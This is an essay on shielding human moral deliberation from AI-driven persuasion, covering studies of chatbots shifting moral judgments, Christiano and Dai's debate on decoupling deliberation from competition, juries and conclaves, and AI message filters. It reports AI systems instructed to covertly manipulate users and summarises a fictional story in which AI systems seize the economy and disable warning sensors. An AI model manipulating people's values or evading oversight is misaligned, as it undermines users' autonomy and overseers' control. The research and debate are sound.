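# Protected Environments for Human Moral Reflection Under Advanced AI

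## What a protected environment for moral reflection is

A protected environment for moral reflection is a setting in which people work out what they value, or what they ought to do, under rules that limit what can reach them, from whom, how fast and when. Moral reflection includes reading, talking and thinking alone, so the rules may cover what people read and whom they talk to. A sequestered jury is a small example. Jurors give up newspapers and outside conversation for the length of the trial, and a judge decides which evidence they hear. Some writers on AI safety want something similar for moral questions because AI systems now change minds more effectively than skilled humans do, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

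### Why AI makes moral thinking a safety question

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants. He separates this from the problem of "figuring out which thing is right". By his definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person wanted apples. He expects a good assistant to ask when the matter is important enough, but asking only gives it the person's own answer.

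That answer may be a moral mistake. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill uses Aristotle as an example in an interview that the forum writer MichaelA (2020) included in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he thought slavery was justified because some people's good life depended on it. An AI system aligned with him would have helped him run a household with slaves. Christiano accepts this, but he regards such errors as less urgent than alignment and expects them to need different techniques. He has argued elsewhere for keeping deliberation separate from competition for influence.

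So people still have to do the moral thinking, and the AI systems that help them with it can also distort it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that users were losing hold of their own judgement. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. While talking with an assistant, she comes to believe, without noticing the change, that economic needs should override protection. Her beliefs about the ecological facts are still accurate, but her value judgement is no longer authentically hers. Severe cases of such patterns appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and nobody had set out to mislead these users. The study measured the potential for such distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what a user valued beforehand.

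*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to shift people's moral judgments. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed some of the acts with the chatbot, which argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Among people who were pushed in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot urged strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it urged leniency. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing, and no less likeable, than a neutral one. The sample is small, and every push went towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings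 tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. If they are right, the chatbot's instructions made the same person stricter about one act and more lenient about another.

### Manipulation and legitimate argument

Adversarial optimization means choosing messages for their effect on a person's conclusions, whether or not the person would endorse that kind of influence. For example, a company that wants customers or a campaign that wants votes can write many messages, see which ones persuade people, and send more of those. AI systems make this easy to do. The term describes how the sender chooses a message, whatever the message's quality, so it can apply to a true and relevant argument.

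Whether a message is manipulative depends on what it does to the person who receives it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or diminishes a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as getting what one wants from someone without their full awareness or understanding. The two definitions can differ on ordinary cases. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* is a friend who makes clear that he will sulk if he does not get his way. His target may see what he is doing and still give in. Manipulation is better defined as influence that works in a way the person would reject if they understood it, which covers both the sulking friend and the hidden persuader. A legitimate argument, by contrast, is one that a person would,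 on reflection, be glad to have heard, even if it changes their mind.

The two can be hard to tell apart in writing. Suppose a mother receives two messages just before voting on whether her town should pay to protect the people who will live there in a hundred years. One reads: "You have said you would do anything for your daughter. One day she may love a grandchild as you love her, and that child will be alive in 2120. Should the date make the child matter less?" The other reads: "You have said you would do anything for your daughter. One day she may ask what you did tonight for the people who come after her. Could you face her if you had voted no?"

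Both messages start from her own words, use her daughter, end in a question, and contain no false statements. The message about the grandchild raises a consideration she may have missed, and she may well be glad of it. The message about facing her daughter plays on her dread of reproach and contains no information about the people whose lives are at stake. Most readers would call it a guilt trip, but many decent people test a decision by imagining how they would explain it to their children, and she may be one of them. Suppose, though, that her daughter is in hospital, and the sender picked the grandchild message from a thousand drafts because tests showed that parents give way to it when a child is ill. She might resent it bitterly once she knew. A reader who has only the text cannot tell which message helps her reflect and which manipulates her.

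Asking the person afterwards is a weaker remedy than one would hope, because the message has already changed the person who answers. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users did come to regret personal messages the assistant had written for them ("it wasn't me"), but only after sending them.

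### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for careful moral thinking is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would settle what it values before taking steps it cannot undo, such as spreading through the galaxy. MacAskill was using the term in interviews by 2018. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up in a passage of his book *The Precipice* (2020) that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. Ord writes that once humanity has secured itself against destruction, it can take its time deciding which future would be best.

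In the interviews that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill describes a version in which perhaps ten billion people debate for 10,000 years. AI systems would do moral philosophy alongside them, supplying arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements of right and wrong themselves, or hand them over very gradually. MacAskill wants as little locked in as possible, and he thinks it would be reckless simply to tell a very capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it. He argues that the delay would sacrifice almost nothing, because 10,000 years is the same share of a billion-year future as about seven hours is of an eighty-year life. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry records estimates of the right length ranging from centuries to a million years.

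In replies to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the researcher Wei Dai, Ord says that only radical technologies and choices would wait for the reflection, whereas critics have taken the idea to mean a ban on new technology until philosophers finish their work. Ord also says he always pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believes MacAskill did too, but MacAskill's 2018 description refers to "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which reads more naturally as placing the reflection after superintelligence.

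There are two objections to relying on protected environments. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, points out that leaving the hard moral questions to wise and careful descendants helps only in futures where wise and careful people are in charge, and those futures need the help least. Dai thinks people are too flawed for more time alone to be enough, partly because flattery and plausible philosophical arguments sway them so easily. He argues that even a humanity safe from every other danger could go wrong early on and end in value drift, a change in people's values that they would not endorse, rather than moral progress. Ord replies that such traps should develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, based on the last three thousand years. That was a fair reading of the historical record, but it is less reassuring when a chatbot can shift a moral judgement in one conversation.

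A protected environment is much smaller than a long reflection, and either can exist without the other. Humanity could reflect for centuries without any protected environments, and Ord would prefer something close to that because he fears that a formal structure could itself get the process stuck. A group could also seclude itself for a weekend to consider a single decision.

### One hundred people and one question

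Suppose that 100 people spend a year deciding how much weight to give future generations, and that a government has promised to plan by their answer. Their answer can be a yearly rate, *r*, at which future harms lose importance, so that a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same harm today. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a death 200 years from now counts for 82 per cent of a death today. At 1 per cent it counts for 14 per cent, and at 3 per cent for about 0.3 per cent. A change of less than one percentage point in the group's answer can therefore cut the weight given to a death two centuries away by a factor of six.

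Outside parties therefore care a great deal about what the hundred decide. A mining company with waste to bury wants a high rate. A foundation that pays for long-term projects wants a rate near zero. Each has strong AI systems, has read everything the participants ever posted online, and can write each of them a different message every day while they are trying to find out what they think.

Whoever sets and enforces the rules for them is the administrator, who has four kinds of limit to work with.

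**Restricted channels** limit how messages can reach participants. For example, the administrator might let outsiders contact them only through a single public text board. This is meant to prevent private, tailored approaches, such as a phone call in a synthetic copy of a brother's voice. All hundred participants can see and criticize whatever the mining company posts on the board. Channels also differ in bandwidth, the amount of information they can carry to a person. Plain text carries far less than video, so a sender has fewer ways to influence people other than by argument.

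**Vetted interlocutors** are people or AI systems that someone has checked before they may talk with participants. The danger is a concealed advocate, such as the friendly geologist at lunch who is paid by the company, or the AI tutor that the foundation has instructed to lean towards zero. With vetting, participants have to trust whoever does the checking instead of the interlocutor.

**Rate limits** cap how fast or how often messages may arrive, to keep people from being persuaded by volume rather than argument. If the company can post four hundred well-sourced claims in a morning, nobody will check most of them, and many will go unanswered. A cap gives critics time to reply, but it does little about a single message that is very well argued and wrong.

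**Delayed exposure** holds back a message, or a decision based on it, for a fixed time. It protects against influence that depends on timing, such as a photograph of a flooded village that arrives the night before a vote. If the administrator holds everything for a week, people's fear can fade and someone can find out where the photograph came from. The delay does not help if the effect persists and nobody uses the time to check.

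All four are forms of insulation, which means keeping some or all outside messages from participants. An administrator could extend them to block every outside message.

### What insulation costs

Insulation keeps out good arguments as well as bad ones. An administrator can easily see a message's sender, length, timing and route, but none of these shows whether a participant would, on reflection, be glad to have read it. The best case for a rate near zero may come in a very long message from an unvetted stranger on the last evening. A reply under Dai's post argues that moral progress comes from ideas spreading through a large network of people with different blind spots, who correct one another. Its writer doubts that even hundreds of like-minded people in one building would arrive at the right ethics. Aristotle's mistake about slavery, for example, would have gone unchallenged in a sealed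 room of his friends.

A protected environment also needs an administrator, who chooses the hundred participants, words the question, approves the interlocutors and decides what counts as a breach. Each of these choices can bias the result even if no improper message gets through. Capture occurs when administrators, or parties who influence them, turn a protected environment to their own ends. A mining company that cannot reach the participants has a strong incentive to influence the few people who do the vetting, and stricter limits strengthen that incentive. The participants would have trouble noticing capture, because they see only what gets through.

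## The case for separating moral reflection from the contest for influence

Given these drawbacks, anyone who proposes insulation needs a strong reason. Wei Dai gave one in 2018, when he described two ways AI systems could corrupt people's values even if every system did what its owner wanted.

### How AI could corrupt people's values

AI could distort people's moral judgement by accident. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples, inputs chosen or altered to produce a wrong answer, and in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be sturdier. He thinks our moral judgements make sense only within a fairly small range of situations and may be close to random outside it. A helpful AI system could quickly take someone out of that range by giving her more power than her moral thinking can keep up with. It could also do harm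 while trying to learn what she wants. A system that tries thousands of options and keeps those she responds to most strongly will find some that merely exploit a weakness, such as a game she cannot put down. If she asks for the best argument on a moral question, she may get one that is wrong but that she cannot resist.

People could also change each other's values on purpose. If many people own powerful AI systems, each can gain by using a system to change what the others value. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job, because the attacker can measure success. The mining company only has to check whether a participant now favours a higher rate, and adjust its next message. A system that defends the participant has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Dai also thinks people with simple, settled values have an advantage over people who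 are unsure. A man who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI system to block every message that might change his mind, and by his own standards he loses nothing. Someone who is still working out what is right needs to hear from other people. Cutting off all contact would keep manipulators out, but Dai expects it would badly damage a person's moral development.

Dai argues that if a judgement is effectively random, it is odd to call it the person's real value and build a future around it. This is his answer to the objection that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard, so there is nothing to corrupt. A more practical objection is that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason and can notice when an argument conflicts with a gut feeling. That protects them against human persuaders much of the time. Dai doubts it would hold against much stronger optimization,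 and cites cults and Nazism as cases where it failed against ordinary humans. The Hong Kong experiment gives his doubt a little support, since the participants whose ratings moved found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

### Pausing the contest or decoupling from it

Christiano agrees with Dai that manipulating people's values is much easier than deliberating well. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that he thinks most often about the danger of misaligned AI, though he sees other ways for AI to go badly. That year he also argued that, in addition to obedient AI systems, people would need a way to keep their thinking separate from their competition with one another.

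He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and from one another, settling disagreements, and finding better ways to do all this. Moral reflection is a large part of it. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He argues that deliberation lets people become who they want to be, whereas competition favours those who can win, who hand decisions to the first available AI system, and who adopt "whatever ideologies are most memetically fit", meaning the ones that spread best.

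This selection can be strong. Suppose two moral views each start with half of a population, and one view's following grows 5 per cent a year faster than the other's because it has better slogans. After fifty years, about 92 per cent of people hold that view, although nobody has found a better argument for it. Christiano expects competition to speed up as AI systems begin to compete on people's behalf, and he fears this will change people's values in ways they never chose.

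The obvious remedy is to pause the competition, which Christiano does not dismiss but considers too uncertain to rely on. Suppose two rival states disagree about what to do with the Moon's resources and agree to stop competing until they have thought the matter through. Halting their armies would not be enough, because any economic growth that favours one of them would shift the balance of power before they finish talking.

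His alternative is to decouple deliberation from competition, so that the states keep competing but the competition does not affect what their people conclude. A pause is a special case of this, in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Without AI, decoupling works poorly, because if the states competed now and deliberated later, decades of rivalry would change the people doing the deliberating.

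Christiano thinks AI systems could make this separation work better. The people of each state would leave the competing to systems that earn money, defend them and build up influence that can serve any purpose, while the people reflected at their own pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they would direct the systems to use that influence to achieve it. As the systems improved, each person's contribution to the contest would shrink towards nothing, so nobody would fall behind by spending time on reflection.

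Separating moral reflection from the contest for influence depends on three conditions. First, the AI systems competing for influence must really work for their owners. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, those goals will determine the future, whatever people think in the meantime. Second, the systems must be able to protect people from the harmful effects of the contest. Third, they must be as good at gaining influence as systems that have no human owners to wait for. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that a loyal system could copy for its owner whatever an AI system with its own goals could do to gain long-run influence.

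Dai doubts this last part. A loyal system that respects its owner's wishes will also act on her mistaken ones, and rival systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to a system with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. I don't think either worry is fatal, but both mean that decoupling requires people to make some sound decisions before they have reflected.

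He imagined many people now alive continuing to live in familiar ways, isolated from what they cannot understand, talking, gradually changing their norms and raising children. At first he had in mind ten years or more, perhaps a generation. When a reader asked whether competitors for space would wait that long, he conceded that they might not. He estimated that each year of waiting would lose roughly a billionth of the future's value, but a rival could still gain from moving first. His best guess was that people would quickly agree not to penalise those who took their time.

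The hundred people deciding on a discount rate are a small-scale example of this. The mining company and the foundation can go on competing for land, money and votes while the participants think. But the government's promise gives them a reason to compete over the participants' answer as well.

### Why talk gets in the way

Separating moral reflection from the contest for influence would be fairly easy if people reflected alone. Christiano's account of where this decoupling breaks down starts from the fact that they do not. People need to talk to settle what they want together. Other people know things we do not, and their company keeps us sane. Hearing a good argument from someone who believes it is often the only way to judge a view fairly. But each of these conversations is also a chance to filter the facts, mislead, or play on fears, and a speaker may do all three in the same sentence.

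Christiano adds that the possibility of manipulation spoils people's thinking even before anyone is manipulated. If the two states expect to negotiate, each has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, to out-argue it. That may push them to rely on AI systems they do not trust, even though both would rather go slowly. Larger groups create more opportunities for manipulation, such as bending the group's rules or getting more than a fair share of everyone's attention. Christiano does not think aligned AI solves this, and he says he has no clean answer.

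Christiano's partial remedies are separation and agreement. Under separation, the groups deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time, and reconvene when they are ready. In the meantime they might keep trading, but they could not really learn from each other. Reconvening is the hard part, because either side may have decided while apart to treat the other as a target, and neither can tell whether what the other says at the first meeting is an honest conclusion or a prepared attack. A group that has done nothing wrong will struggle to prove it, and he suspects that good-faith negotiation with a group that has turned hostile may be impossible until technology has matured. He suggests that the groups could share detailed records of their history, or that members could join new communities built for the purpose, whose origins everyone can check, though he calls these approaches exotic.

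Suppose the administrator splits the hundred people into ten rooms of ten for six months. Nine rooms settle on rates below 0.5 per cent and one settles on 3 per cent. The members of that room may have found an argument that the others missed, or the mining company may have manipulated them. If they now argue their case to the other ninety, the administrator has to choose between letting in possible manipulation and silencing people who may be right. Complete transcripts from the room would help, though they show only what people said and wrote, and perhaps not why it persuaded them. The split makes the company's task harder, since it would have to reach several rooms to control the overall result. That advantage disappears if a single administrator vets the interlocutors for all ten.

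The other remedy is to agree early not to manipulate, before anyone suspects anyone else of using the agreement to gain power. A whole society could adopt this norm, or smaller communities could adopt it for themselves, but it is hard to define what the norm forbids. Dai replied that a sane civilization would already have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, and that almost nobody was doing so. Small groups whose members trust each other can manage without a definition. But another reader pointed out that such groups may reflect well and then find that nobody outside believes what they report.

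Christiano argues that people who do not yet know who will end up powerful have a reason to agree to treat each other with respect. Once one side can see that it has won, it has less reason to do so, and the chance of a fair agreement may be gone for good. If they deliberate slowly, they are likely to miss that chance, because the contest outside continues at full speed. He suggests, among other things, that both sides isolate themselves from news of the contest until they have reached agreement. This argument for insulation applies even to accurate news. Learning that the mining company has just bought half the region could make the participants bargain instead of think.

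Decoupling also takes advantages away from people who are winning now. Limits on advertising hurt those with money to spend on it, and limits on shouting hurt those whose views are most persuasive when shouted. Christiano expects these people to use their advantages to block the limits while they can, so he expects the politics to be messy.

### What competition weeds out

Competition may also be useful. Christiano calls it an important sanity check and finds the prospect of removing it scary, although on balance he favours decoupling moral reflection from it. If people's resources no longer depend on how well they think, a great deal could go to projects that nobody would really want.

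Alice does not care what happens with her share of the future and never wants to think about it. Normally, people who care more would outcompete her. I find this the weakest of his cases, because her share would go to whoever most wants influence, and there is no reason to expect that person to be wiser. A rule that left her resources unused until she or someone she chose took an interest seems no worse.

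Competition helps correct a community that keeps getting facts wrong and making terrible decisions. If it is wrong about medicine or engineering, it will lose people and money, and others will notice. Competition helps much less with moral mistakes, because it discourages beliefs that harm the people who hold them, and moral errors often harm someone else. A slave-owning household could be rich, and Aristotle's errors about slavery did his city no harm that competition would have made it notice.

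Charlie is careless enough that, given time, he will build a dangerous AI system or drive himself mad. Competition would normally reduce his influence step by step before he did too much damage. But competition also pushes careful people to hurry, and a single dangerous system could harm everyone before Charlie has lost any influence. In his case, directly restricting the dangerous act looks better than waiting for rivals to overtake him.

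Christiano leans toward this kind of separation, though he says he has no settled view. He thinks a careful deliberator would look for choices that would lose out "in the wild" and ask whether she endorses them anyway. He fears that most people would not do this unprompted, so he considers temporary restrictions that relax once people pass some fairly high bar of competence. He also suggests keeping safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

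Dai goes much further, suggesting that human deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. On his account, present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards may drift as clothing fashions do, since people partly use beliefs to show which group they belong to. Another reader points out that people argue partly to look clever or loyal and to win allies. If AI systems take over the competing, it is unclear what will keep people arguing, or whether they will argue better.

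Dai guessed that bad deliberation would waste well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures and do little about the hard ones, so by his figures removing that discipline would lose about 5 per cent of the future's value. Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, only of recent backsliding, including people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen and could not be talked out of it. Christiano thought people mostly recover from such errors unless something lets them lock in a bad view, so he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

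In a protected environment, the length of stay matters more than either man's total. A hundred people who meet for a year have little time to drift, and they know they will have to defend their answer to outsiders. A community that reflects for three generations has far more time to drift and no such defense to prepare for.

### Juries, conclaves and election silence

Societies have long isolated people who make important decisions, usually for days or weeks. Jury sequestration is the best-studied case. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes jurors living together in a hotel, where guards keep reporters away. Judges may also order partial sequestration, in which jurors stay together during the day but sleep at home. The aim is for the jury to decide on the evidence admitted in court, where both sides can challenge it.

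Publicity seems to influence jurors. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy studied 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Before deliberating, jurors who had seen publicity against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had seen publicity against the prosecution were the least likely. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 measured effects, also found that publicity moved opinions in the direction it favoured, though the size of the effect depended on the type of crime and how the study was done. Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar featured in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, is not convinced that publicity matters much in real trials and thinks the belief in a strong effect is massively overstated.

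Discussion may undo some of the bias without isolating people. The review *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* reports a mock murder trial in which hostile publicity raised the number of individual guilty votes, but juries that had deliberated reached similar numbers of guilty verdicts whatever they had read. This supports open discussion, but it is only one mock trial, and its jurors saw newspaper-style coverage that was not tailored to each of them.

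All of this research concerns what people read before a trial, but sequestration can keep out only what arrives after it begins. The experiments show why a judge might want to isolate a jury, but not whether isolation changes verdicts. New York came closest to a direct test. The state used to require sequestration in all criminal cases, at a cost of about $4 million a year. A 1995 law let judges send deliberating juries home for the night, except in trials for the most serious felonies. Opponents predicted more mistrials, but courts across the state did not see an increase. Mistrial counts, however, don't show whether the verdicts were any better or worse.

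The drawbacks of sequestering juries are easier to see. Welty reports that isolating the O.J. Simpson jury cost nearly $3 million and that its members revolted against the restrictions. The National Center for State Courts advises judges to sequester juries only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time. Welty could not recall a single sequestered jury in North Carolina. He cites a 2008 study that counted sequestration in 24 per cent of trials, but suspects that it used a very broad definition.

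Isolation can also bias the verdict it is meant to protect. Miserable jurors may give in to the majority to get home sooner, or take their anger out on one side. Isolated jurors spend their days with court officers, whom people tend to associate with the prosecution, so the staff who shield them from outside influence may influence them too. Isolation also changes who can serve. When New York relaxed its rule, juries became more representative because people whose family duties or religion had ruled out nights in a hotel could join. Isolating the hundred participants for a whole year would raise the same problem, and a group without single parents or carers might well think differently about future generations.

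Whether isolation damages jurors' health is less clear. *Trauma in the courtroom* cites mostly American research in which as many as half of jurors showed symptoms such as intrusive thoughts or trouble sleeping, but disturbing evidence can cause these symptoms even in jurors who go home every evening. In a British study of 64 jurors who volunteered, feeling cut off from family was one source of distress. The largest British study, of 1,175 jurors, found that most thought well of the experience.

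In a papal conclave, cardinals under the age of eighty elect a pope behind locked doors, without telephones or newspapers, and the staff who serve them swear secrecy. Locking them in began largely as a way to hurry them. After the cardinals at Viterbo took almost three years to choose a pope, Gregory X, whom they elected in 1271, ordered that future electors be locked in and their food reduced to bread, water and wine if they took too long. Later the locks were also meant to keep rulers from interfering, but they could not stop influence that came in through a legitimate elector. At the 1903 conclave, Cardinal Puzyna announced the Austrian emperor's veto of Cardinal Rampolla, who had been leading. Pius X, who was elected instead, banned the veto soon afterwards.

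The current conclave rules resemble Christiano's remedies in some respects. Cardinals may discuss the election, but they may not make pacts or promises that bind their votes. They also hold open-ended discussions for days beforehand with cardinals too old to vote, so they hear most of the arguments before they are isolated.

Pre-election silence stops campaigning without isolating voters. In France, official campaigning ends at midnight on the Friday before a Sunday vote. The rule gives voters a quiet day to think and is supposed to prevent last-minute claims that nobody has time to answer. But attackers can plan around the deadline. On the Friday evening before the 2017 presidential run-off, a few hours before the silence began, someone published a large cache of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. His staff issued a statement before midnight, and the electoral commission asked the media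 not to publish the contents. Macron won with about two-thirds of the vote, so the leak clearly did not decide the election, but it is unclear from one result how much the silence contributed to that.

The United States Supreme Court identified the difficulty in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), when it struck down an Alabama law that made it a crime for a newspaper editor to publish an election-day editorial urging people to vote a particular way. The Court observed that the law let anyone make a charge on the eve of the election but made it a crime to answer that charge the next day.

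## Screening messages with AI filters and vetted interlocutors

Unlike Alabama's blanket ban, a filter that judged each message separately could let through a reply to a last-minute accusation. The most detailed account of how such a filter might work comes from a 2021 exchange between Christiano and Dai in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In this fictional story, AI systems take over the economy, people lose the ability to check what the systems are doing, and the systems eventually disable the sensors that would have reported a disaster. Christiano thought that AI systems in such a world would at least keep adversarial content away from most people. Dai asked how they could do this unless everyone retreated into a bubble with a few trusted people and AI systems.

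### Reading the message before the person does

Christiano imagines a future in which far more messages circulate than anyone could read, so he ignores most of what strangers send. Laws and monitoring in the spaces he moves through usually prevent attackers from forcing messages on him, much as they usually prevent attackers from shooting him. AI systems read the remaining messages first and tell him what effect each one is meant to have, and he decides whether to read it and how to respond.

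Anyone who wants his attention would also put down a deposit, or accept legal liability, against effects that he would judge harmful on reflection. Attacks would then cost money on average, even if the filter misses most of them. Suppose a manipulative message is worth $1,000 to the mining company and someone eventually catches one such message in twenty. A deposit of more than $20,000 would make sending it unprofitable on average. But honest senders would have to put down the same deposit, and if the arbiters wrongly condemn one honest message in two hundred, each honest message costs its sender $100 on average. A foundation can afford that, but a retired teacher with an unusual argument probably can't, and she would also need the $20,000 up front.

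Christiano expected some people to be more careful than others, as they are with computer security. The people easiest to manipulate would in some sense stop shaping the future for a while, though he expected many to return later with help from states that still cared about their welfare. Anyone who wants moral reflection to include everybody would concede a lot by accepting this. Christiano thought the problem did not look especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilization to cope with.

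His own story shows a risk of relying on such reports. In it, people train AI watchdogs to explain which developments are dangerous, and for a time the warnings lead to real changes. But a system trained to find alarming stories can always find one. Eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, and people stop listening. The same could happen with a filter that is rewarded for flagging messages.

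### Spotting manipulation and composing it

The design depends on Christiano's argument that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing it. Suppose the mining company's AI system writes a thousand drafts, predicts how each would affect a particular participant, and sends the one with the largest predicted effect. A defender with an equally capable system can run the same prediction on the message that arrives, and will see that it is likely to push the participant towards a high discount rate for some reason she would not endorse. Christiano admitted that the defender has to guard against every approach, while the attacker needs only one that works. He thought deposits, liability and the freedom to ignore people would partly offset this disadvantage.

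Experiments give the claim mixed support. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, measured how far 1,035 conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved people's beliefs. Participants asked for advice on matters such as money, health or relationships, and in some conversations the model had instructions to serve someone else's interests. Existing tools for detecting manipulation look for tactics such as guilt and flattery, and their results correlated only weakly with how far a person's beliefs moved, at best 0.137. General-purpose language models estimated the change better from the transcripts. According to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of the study from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-4o was the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.436, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in belief change.

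So GPT-4o could estimate only roughly whom it had persuaded. This is weaker evidence against Christiano's view than it seems, because GPT-4o may not have predicted its effects any better while writing. An attacker who has measured results on thousands of people would know much more about these effects than a defender who sees one message at a time. Newer models may estimate these effects better, though they may also persuade better.

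Warnings can help a good deal when a filter detects something. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that discloses an AI agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Without the interface, people moved 15.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the belief the agent was pushing, compared with 3.3 points with it. This is close to what Christiano wants from his filter, but it is odd that naming tactics works so well when tactic detectors are so poor at predicting how far people's beliefs move. Perhaps the labels make people warier of whatever the agent says. If so, labelling a sound argument would make it less persuasive too.

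### What an equally informed filter could do

Christiano worked through a simple case in which X is the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation. For one of the hundred participants, X is the discount rate she would settle on if she could think about it as long and as well as possible. Nobody can observe X. Her AI system has access only to X′, the rate she reports after thinking in the real world, and acts on X″, its best estimate of X. The mining company sends her a message that will distort X′, hoping the distortion will carry through to X″.

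If her system has all the information the company has, the company cannot expect to move X″ in a direction it chooses. Suppose the message adds one percentage point to the rate its reader would otherwise report. She reports 1.5 per cent, the system subtracts the point, and X″ is 0.5 per cent, the same as without the message. The same reasoning covers messages with less regular effects, because if the company could predict that X″ would rise, the system could predict it too and would already have raised its estimate.

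Even if the company cannot steer her judgement, it can still make her report less informative. As Christiano noted, few messages would shift every reader by the same amount, so her report becomes a poorer guide to X. At the extreme, a message might lead everyone who reads it to report 3 per cent. Her report would then contain no information about X, and the system would have to fall back on its prior estimate.

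Christiano listed several omissions from the simple case. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that produces X. Deferring to an AI system's owner differs from treating her opinion as evidence, and a participant who says 1.5 per cent may be angry to learn that her system recorded 0.5. Other people's views are also evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. Dai's objection turned out to depend mostly on this last point.

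### Five messages or twenty-nine

Dai had in mind an attacker who imitates an ordinary conversation about what is right. Christiano gave a simple version in which the attacker samples several things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever best serves the attacker's purpose. Each message is natural on its own, and the manipulation lies entirely in which one the attacker chooses.

Suppose the company's system drafts ten natural arguments about the discount rate for each message and always sends one that favours a high rate, while an honest correspondent's arguments favour a high rate half the time. The company will nearly always have something to send, since the chance that none of ten drafts favours a high rate is about one in a thousand. It is therefore about twice as likely as an honest correspondent to send a message favouring a high rate. Four such messages in a row are about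 16 to 1 evidence that the sender is the company, and five are about 32 to 1. If the threshold for suspicion is 20 to 1, the filter reaches it at the fifth message.

If honest arguments favour a high rate 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because the case for a high rate is stronger, each message multiplies the evidence by only 1.11, and the filter needs 29 messages to reach 20 to 1.

Evidence of 20 to 1 puts the odds that a sender is an attacker at 20 to 1 only if half of all senders are attackers. If one sender in a hundred is an attacker, the filter needs considerably more messages before it should be that confident.

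| Share of honest arguments that favour a high rate | Messages until the evidence is 20 to 1 | Messages until an attack is 20 times likelier than not, if 1 sender in 100 is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 | 11 |
| 75 per cent | 11 | 27 |
| 90 per cent | 29 | 73 |

An attacker can slow detection further. If honest arguments split evenly and the company lets one message in four go against its own interest, the filter needs about 23 messages on average to reach 20 to 1, even if it tests for exactly that mixture. The company can also write under many names, so that no single sender builds up a record. Rate limits slow detection too. If each outsider may send one message a month, 29 messages take more than two years, but the hundred participants have only one year.

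### How a filter could lock in a mistake

Everything in the table depends on the left-hand column, which the filter has to estimate from a model of what honest people say. If the model puts the share of honest messages favouring a high rate at 50 per cent when it is really 90 per cent, about 59 per cent of honest correspondents will send five messages in a row that favour a high rate, and the filter will treat them all as suspects. When the model doesn't account for the strength of the case for a conclusion, a stronger case makes its honest advocates look more like attackers.

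Dai made this point about whole societies. He guessed that a filter would model what an uncompromised person might naturally say and flag anything at the edges of that model. Because people change their minds, the model would also have to include how they change them. Suppose someone comes to an unexpected moral view and wants to discuss it with a friend. Her AI system might warn her that saying it will make the friend's filter more suspicious and raise the chance of a block, and ask if she still wants to go ahead. Many people would keep quiet. Dai concluded that moral progress would then depend more on what the filters expect and let through than on what people think.

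He also saw no obvious way to repair a bad filter later, so errors in the early models could become permanent. Anyone who proposed a better model of honest change would be asking others to alter their defences, as an attacker would. A filter built on respectable opinion in Aristotle's Athens might have put the natural share of arguments against slavery at 2 per cent. Even if whoever controlled the filter had no bad intentions, one sincere argument against slavery would then have counted as 50 to 1 evidence of an attack, given an attacker with enough drafts to choose from.

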